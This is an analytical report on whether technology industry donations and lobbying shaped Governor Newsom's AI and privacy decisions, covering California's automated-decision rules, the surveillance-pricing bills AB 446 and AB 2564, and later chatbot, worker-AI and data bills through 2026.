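The clearest example of a company helping to set its own obligations is a deal from the same year. Lawmakers shelved a bill that would have made Google and Meta pay news outlets for distributing their work. Instead, Google and the state were expected to spend $250 million over five years on journalism and AI research. Newsom took part in the deal and agreed to contribute public money, but the unions representing journalists were not included in the negotiations. Consumer Watchdog cited the deal when it criticized the browser veto. However, newspaper publishers supported the deal, so Google was not the only party to get something it wanted.

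Varian obtained Newsom's official calendars for the first seven months of 2025, which show some of the people he talked to. They list a call scheduled in June with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but Consumer Watchdog does not appear in them. Newsom's office said he meets with a broad range of people to inform himself, but wouldn't discuss particular conversations.

The calendars list only formal, planned meetings. Newsom's office redacted some entries and would not confirm that every meeting took place. The records stop in July, before the weeks when Newsom decides on most bills, so they don't show who met with him just before those decisions. They also don't show that he shut out public-interest groups in general, since he scheduled a meeting with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was criticizing his housing bills.

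The Amodei call is weak evidence for Consumer Watchdog's theory. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, the AI safety law Newsom signed that September, while other technology companies raised concerns about it, so if Amodei influenced Newsom, it was probably toward signing a regulation.

### How to tell influence from agreement

Companies give to politicians who already agree with them, and they lobby hardest on the bills that would cost them the most. We would therefore expect donations and lobbying to coincide with some of Newsom's vetoes even if neither had any effect on him. Better evidence would come from cases where he would be expected to decide one way if industry had influenced him and another way if he were following his existing views.

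Newsom has made several decisions that went against donors. In 2024 he signed limits on addictive social media feeds over the objections of a trade group whose members include Meta, Facebook's parent, even though Facebook had been his largest source of behested payments in 2020. In September 2026 he signed 13 bills on protecting children from technology. The same month he approved limits on using AI to fire or monitor workers, though unions had wanted more, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). So donors don't control him, but they could still win a delay or a weaker bill.

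A change of position soon after a private conversation would be stronger evidence of influence. The best example on Newsom's calendars is a call scheduled with the head of Phillips 66 on June 23, 2025. Within days, his administration moved to pause the refinery profit cap, but he had already told officials to work with oil companies on fuel supplies. There is no comparable shift on SB 1047, because he was warning about over-regulating AI in the summer of 2024, before the bill reached him.

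Comparing the bills that technology companies opposed with similar bills they did not oppose would also help. Newsom vetoes some bills that nobody opposes, including two insurance bills in 2026, so a bill he vetoed after industry opposition might have been vetoed anyway. A fair comparison would account for what each bill cost and how hard it was to carry out. It would also need to track amendments, since AB 566 would otherwise count simply as a defeat for Google.

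Companies can also have influence without giving a politician anything. *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (Walters, 2026) argues that the state budget depends on the proceeds of AI stocks. Newsom noted in his SB 1047 veto message that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. A governor might go easy on these companies to protect tax revenue, whether or not they had donated to him. Consumer Watchdog could fairly object to that too, but it is a different charge from trading favors for money.

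### The 2028 campaign

Newsom is preparing to run for president in 2028, according to *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?* (Miller, 2026). A national campaign gives him reason to court wealthy technology donors, but also to regulate them, since 56% of voters in an NBC poll cited by Walters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their 2026 vote for Congress. So far he has become tougher on AI as the race approaches, which is hard to explain by donations alone.

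Technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on California's 2026 elections, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). Much of the state's future AI regulation will depend on the winners of those races rather than on Newsom.

Newsom's remarks at the start of December 2026 are mixed evidence of industry influence. He said he planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for stricter AI laws before the legislature passes them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He also criticized Nvidia's board for reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on President Trump's assurances and without an independent investigation (McCormick, 2026, *Gavin Newsom*).

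But Newsom also said he might welcome technology executives who had supported Trump back into the Democratic fold, and give AI leaders a role in shaping regulations. Common Dreams took the headline of its 2026 article, *‘Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!’*, from one response to the remarks. The remarks show that he wants good relations with these executives, but not what he would give up for their support. He also made them more than two years after the vetoes that Consumer Watchdog wants to explain.

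## How has the dispute shaped Consumer Watchdog's work in Sacramento since 2025?

Since the 2024 vetoes, Consumer Watchdog has run two main technology campaigns in Sacramento, and the dispute with Newsom shows in one of them, over the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. Newsom pressed the agency to do less when it drafted the rules, and the group counted him among those who weakened them. The other campaign, which grew out of the group's own research, opposed surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. Its two bills died in the Legislature without reaching Newsom. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the group in both campaigns. Consumer Watchdog had written in 2024 that Newsom had "joined their team".

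### The automated decision rules

Proposition 24 required the privacy agency to write rules letting people learn about and opt out of automated decisions by businesses. The agency began in 2021, and its early draft was broad. According to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*, the draft covered any decision that used a person's location or biometric data and let workers opt out of AI profiling by their employers. Businesses would also have had to assess the risks before using behavioral advertising, which targets people based on their online activity.

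Alastair Mactaggart, an agency board member who had co-sponsored Proposition 24, was one of the first to object. He argued that the draft went further than the law allowed and asked too much of businesses. According to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*, he also worried that companies would overwhelm the agency's small staff with lawsuits, or get Congress to replace California's protections with weaker federal ones. He had helped create the agency, so it is hard to dismiss him as a voice for industry.

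Newsom wrote to the board in April 2025, about a week after nearly 30 unions and privacy groups had urged it to hold firm. He warned of "significant unintended consequences" and substantial costs, and said the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". The mandate included automated decisions, so the disagreement was over how far the rules should reach. Jake Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, told KQED that the agency's authority was "really broad" and that the letter repeated industry talking points.

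Newsom also wrote in the letter that his office had been raising these concerns with agency staff "over the last year". In Kloczko's account, Mactaggart's doubts came first and the letter followed, along with pressure from industry and legislators, but by Newsom's account his office had been privately pressing the agency for much of that time.

The board approved the main cuts unanimously in early May. It dropped behavioral advertising from the rules and removed the phrase "artificial intelligence." Agency staff estimated that the changes would lower businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90% of the businesses originally covered, according to CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway to track*. The cost figures don't include the value of the protection people lost when most of those businesses became exempt.

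The right to opt out now applies only to "significant decisions" about lending, employment, housing, education and health care. The board removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list. Kloczko's example for essential goods was a grocery service whose algorithm uses customers' income, location and order history to decide who gets the fastest delivery. Delivery speed could matter a great deal during a wildfire or flood, and the revised rules would not address it.

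The board also changed which software is covered, from systems that "substantially facilitate" a human decision to systems that replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. It approved the final version that summer.

Suppose a retailer's software scores 300 job applicants a day and recommends rejecting 250 of them. A manager approves the whole list, spending a few seconds on each name. The earlier wording covered the software because its scores drove the decisions, and would have given the applicants rights to an explanation, an opt-out and an appeal. Under the new wording, the retailer can say the manager made the decisions and the software only provided recommendations. Kloczko warned in Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* that companies would use humans "in name only" to escape the rules.

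The final text guards against this. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, review it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Our manager fails that test, so the applicants keep their rights. But the rule is hard to enforce because the retailer knows how long the manager spent on each name and the applicants don't.

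A manager might read every file for ten minutes but nearly always follow the score. The earlier wording would have covered this case too, but the final wording probably doesn't. That is a real loss for applicants, even if no one cheats.

TechEquity, a nonprofit that works on economic fairness, gave the board the example of Cigna, a health insurer whose doctors had reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim while denying more than 300,000. Such a review would hardly count as human involvement. But because the board had taken insurance off the list, decisions about paying claims may fall outside the rules however little attention a doctor gives them.

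Sensitive data, such as race or immigration status, no longer triggers an opt-out unless a business uses it for one of the listed decisions. Businesses must instead assess the risks of using it, but they don't have to publish the assessments, and regulators see them only on request. At the May meeting, board member Brandie Nonnecke worried that companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded".

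The agency's board chair, Jennifer Urban, said in May that the board had "cut to the bone", but described the final rules as strong, reasonable and clear. Board member Drew Liebert called them balanced and promised privacy groups that this was only the beginning. The agency said it had narrowed the rules to simplify them and reduce costs. Kloczko accepted that Californians would still have more protection than people in most states.

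Newsom's share of responsibility for the retreat is unclear. His letter supported a rollback that others had already proposed. Businesses and their representatives had written 90% of the comments on the draft before the agency held listening sessions in 2024, and some legislators also wanted cuts. The agency had also lost its executive director, Ashkan Soltani, and Vinhcent Le, the board member who led the drafting. Kloczko named most of these pressures and didn't single out the governor. Still, his 2024 complaint about Newsom applies most directly here, because the governor asked for lighter rules and the board adopted them soon afterwards.

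### Surveillance pricing

Consumer Watchdog published its report *Surveillance Price Gouging* in December 2024, less than three months after the vetoes. The report was not necessarily a response to Newsom, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun studying the practice that summer and the group blamed others in its statements about its pricing bills.

For the report, the group requested identical rides for two people at the same time. Lyft charged one person $5 more, and Uber charged one $1 more. The group also found a backpack on Amazon that cost $7 more on a shopper's phone than on their laptop. Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Would Be Illegal Under Newly Proposed California Bill* acknowledged that the reason for the Lyft difference was unclear. A couple of rides can't show that personal data set the price. The group also overstated another case when it said that the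 travel site Orbitz had charged Mac users more for hotel rooms. The Wall Street Journal had found that Orbitz steered Mac users toward pricier hotels, which is different from charging more for the same room.

Other investigators had better evidence. ProPublica found that the Princeton Review priced tutoring by ZIP code, which made Asian customers nearly twice as likely to get a higher price. The FTC found that at least 250 businesses had adopted tools capable of surveillance pricing, but not how many used them that way. A later investigation by Consumer Reports and two partners compared the prices shown to more than 400 Instacart shoppers in four cities. Some would have paid up to 23% more than others for the same item from the same store at the same time. Instacart then said it would end these price experiments. The investigation showed that hidden price differences were common on the service,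 but not that personal data caused them.

In 2025, Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced AB 446 with Consumer Watchdog's help. The bill would have barred businesses from setting a customer's price based on personal data collected through surveillance technology. Consumer Watchdog co-sponsored it with a grocery workers' union, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 446* (2025). Its opponents included airlines, grocers, banks and insurers as well as TechNet.

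The bill passed the Assembly and reached the Senate Appropriations Committee, which narrowed it to grocery stores on August 29. Ward decided not to move the bill forward. In *Assemblymember Ward's "Surveillance Pricing" Bill (AB 446) to become a Two Year* (Ward, 2025), he blamed the committee's amendments and "misinformation from the opposition".

Kloczko agreed with him in Consumer Watchdog's *Industry Disinformation Kills Surveillance Pricing Bill*, writing that Senate leaders seemed to have fallen for a "misunderstanding" about the bill. He complained that opponents had run ads claiming the bill would end discounts for groups such as veterans and students, even though it exempted them. He also called the committee a "black box" because the public can't see how it decides on amendments. His account does not mention Newsom.

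In 2026 Ward tried again with AB 2564, and Consumer Watchdog seems to have played a smaller part this time. In March the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2564 (Ward)* (2026) named only Consumer Reports and TechEquity as co-sponsors. By April the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 2564 (Ward)* (2026) listed Consumer Watchdog as well, but when the group wrote about the bill's defeat, it claimed co-sponsorship only of AB 446.

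The new bill was narrower than the original AB 446. Only public prosecutors could seek financial penalties, though consumers could still ask a court to stop a violation. The version that Assembly committees heard in the spring applied only to retailers selling goods. It would not have covered services such as rides, hotel rooms and tutoring, which excluded several of the best-known examples, including Consumer Watchdog's own test of Lyft and Uber.

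AB 2564 was broader in one respect than the final version of AB 446, which banned only customized price increases. AB 2564 banned customized prices in general, with exceptions for some discounts. A ban on increases alone would be easy to get around, since a store could raise its listed price and then send discounts to everyone it thought wouldn't pay it. But the wider ban made it easier for opponents to say that the bill threatened discounts. The trade group Chamber of Progress told the privacy committee that the bill would treat a grocery coupon like an inflated price. Its examples included offers to win back former customers and discounts on items that shoppers had left in an online cart.

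By August the bill had exceptions for both, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear*. Kloczko also argued that small businesses rarely have the data or software for surveillance pricing. This answers most, but not all, of the complaint about discounts. The Chamber of Commerce also objected in the spring that a store could be liable for using purchased data without knowing how the seller had collected it. Senator Chris Cabaldon, who chairs the Senate's privacy committee, supported regulating the practice but still said the bill would stop small and medium-sized retailers from offering discounts.

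| Stage | AB 446 (2025) | AB 2564 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly privacy committee | 10–3 | 10–4 |
| Assembly floor | 47–20 | 42–21 |
| Senate floor | No vote | 22–14 |
| Outcome | Ward held the bill | No final Assembly vote |

The Senate passed AB 2564 on August 31, the last day of the session, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). The Assembly then had until midnight to approve the Senate's changes. Kloczko wrote that the Assembly "declined" to vote, while Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* described a missed deadline. Both could be true, since the bill's supporters may not have been sure of winning. It had received only 42 votes in the 80-member Assembly in May, and it needed 41 to pass.

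Newsom never had to say whether he would sign either bill. The two-year session is over, so Ward or another legislator would have to introduce a new bill, which would go to a new governor if it passed. The California Retailers Association told Gizmodo that it hoped to begin next year with "the areas where there is genuine agreement".

### Newsom's later decisions

Newsom also signed or vetoed several other technology bills in 2025 and 2026. Other organizations led the campaigns for and against these bills, and the criticism below comes from them, not Consumer Watchdog.

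In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The bill would have kept companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Newsom said the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors. TechNet and other trade groups had made a similar argument, and TechNet thanked him for the veto. Bauer-Kahan accused him of siding with Big Tech, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

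Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, which requires warnings that a chatbot isn't human and protocols for dealing with suicidal users. Two trade groups had come to favor it as the alternative to AB 1064. TechNet, which thanked Newsom for vetoing AB 1064, had opposed SB 243 too.

In 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which goes well beyond SB 243. Companies must either check users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Their chatbots may not encourage harmful conduct or simulate romantic interest, and the law limits advertising aimed at children, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026). SB 1119 regulates what chatbots do with children but does not bar children from using them, which is consistent with Newsom's reason for the 2025 veto.

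Newsom's handling of software that manages workers is harder to defend. In October 2025, he vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems to make decisions about them and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to fire anyone. Newsom called the notice requirements "unfocused". According to EPIC, he also said that lawmakers should first see how well the privacy agency's new rules worked.

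Newsom had asked the agency to scale back those rules six months earlier. CalMatters reported that one objection to the agency's draft was that it usurped the Legislature's role. When the Legislature then passed a bill, Newsom told it to wait for the agency. He signed a successor to SB 7 before 2027, when businesses had to start complying with the automated decision rules, although there is a case for trying one set of rules before adding another.

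That successor, SB 947, requires human review before an employer uses an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Workers can also request the data the system used. The law covers systems that "assist or replace" human judgment, so for these decisions it restores much of what the agency gave up when it dropped "facilitate". A manager who reads each file carefully but relies on the software's score would be using a covered system. Alajaji (2026) counted the law as a win for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* and credited the group's labor partners with championing it.

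In 2026 Newsom also signed SB 690, a bill on lawsuits over website tracking, after lawmakers had narrowed it considerably. California's 1967 wiretapping law lets people sue for $5,000 per violation without proving harm. In 2015 the state added a section on pen registers, devices that record which numbers a phone line calls, and lawyers later applied it to advertising software on websites. The bill's sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, counted about 600 lawsuits in early 2025 and 4,000 roughly 18 months later. Defendants included a bakery and the Sacramento Food Bank.

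SB 690 originally would also have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the wiretapping and recording rules. Privacy and immigrant rights groups opposed it, and in July 2026 its author agreed to limit it to the pen register claims, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). Only the attorney general can now bring those claims over websites and apps, and the change also applies to some pending cases. It benefits large advertising companies as well as small businesses such as bakeries, but people can still sue the advertising companies for wiretapping.

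**Sales of sensitive data.** AB 1542, another of Ward's bills, would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information, including precise location, immigration status and health data. Consumer Reports and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy sponsored it. Ward cited reports that federal immigration authorities had bought location data to track and detain people. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying its "categorical ban" went too far, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

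The Chamber of Commerce had argued that businesses should be able to sell such data if the customer agrees. But people could still have shared their data deliberately under the bill. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1542 (Ward)* (2026) pointed out that California law doesn't treat it as a sale when a customer directs a business to disclose information. Maryland already bans sales of sensitive data outright.

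Newsom did sign other privacy bills that season. One requires data brokers to check for deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45. Another, AB 2561, stops apps and operating systems from overriding a user's privacy settings without consent. It puts a privacy duty on phone software makers, though it doesn't create the phone opt-out signal that he rejected in 2024.
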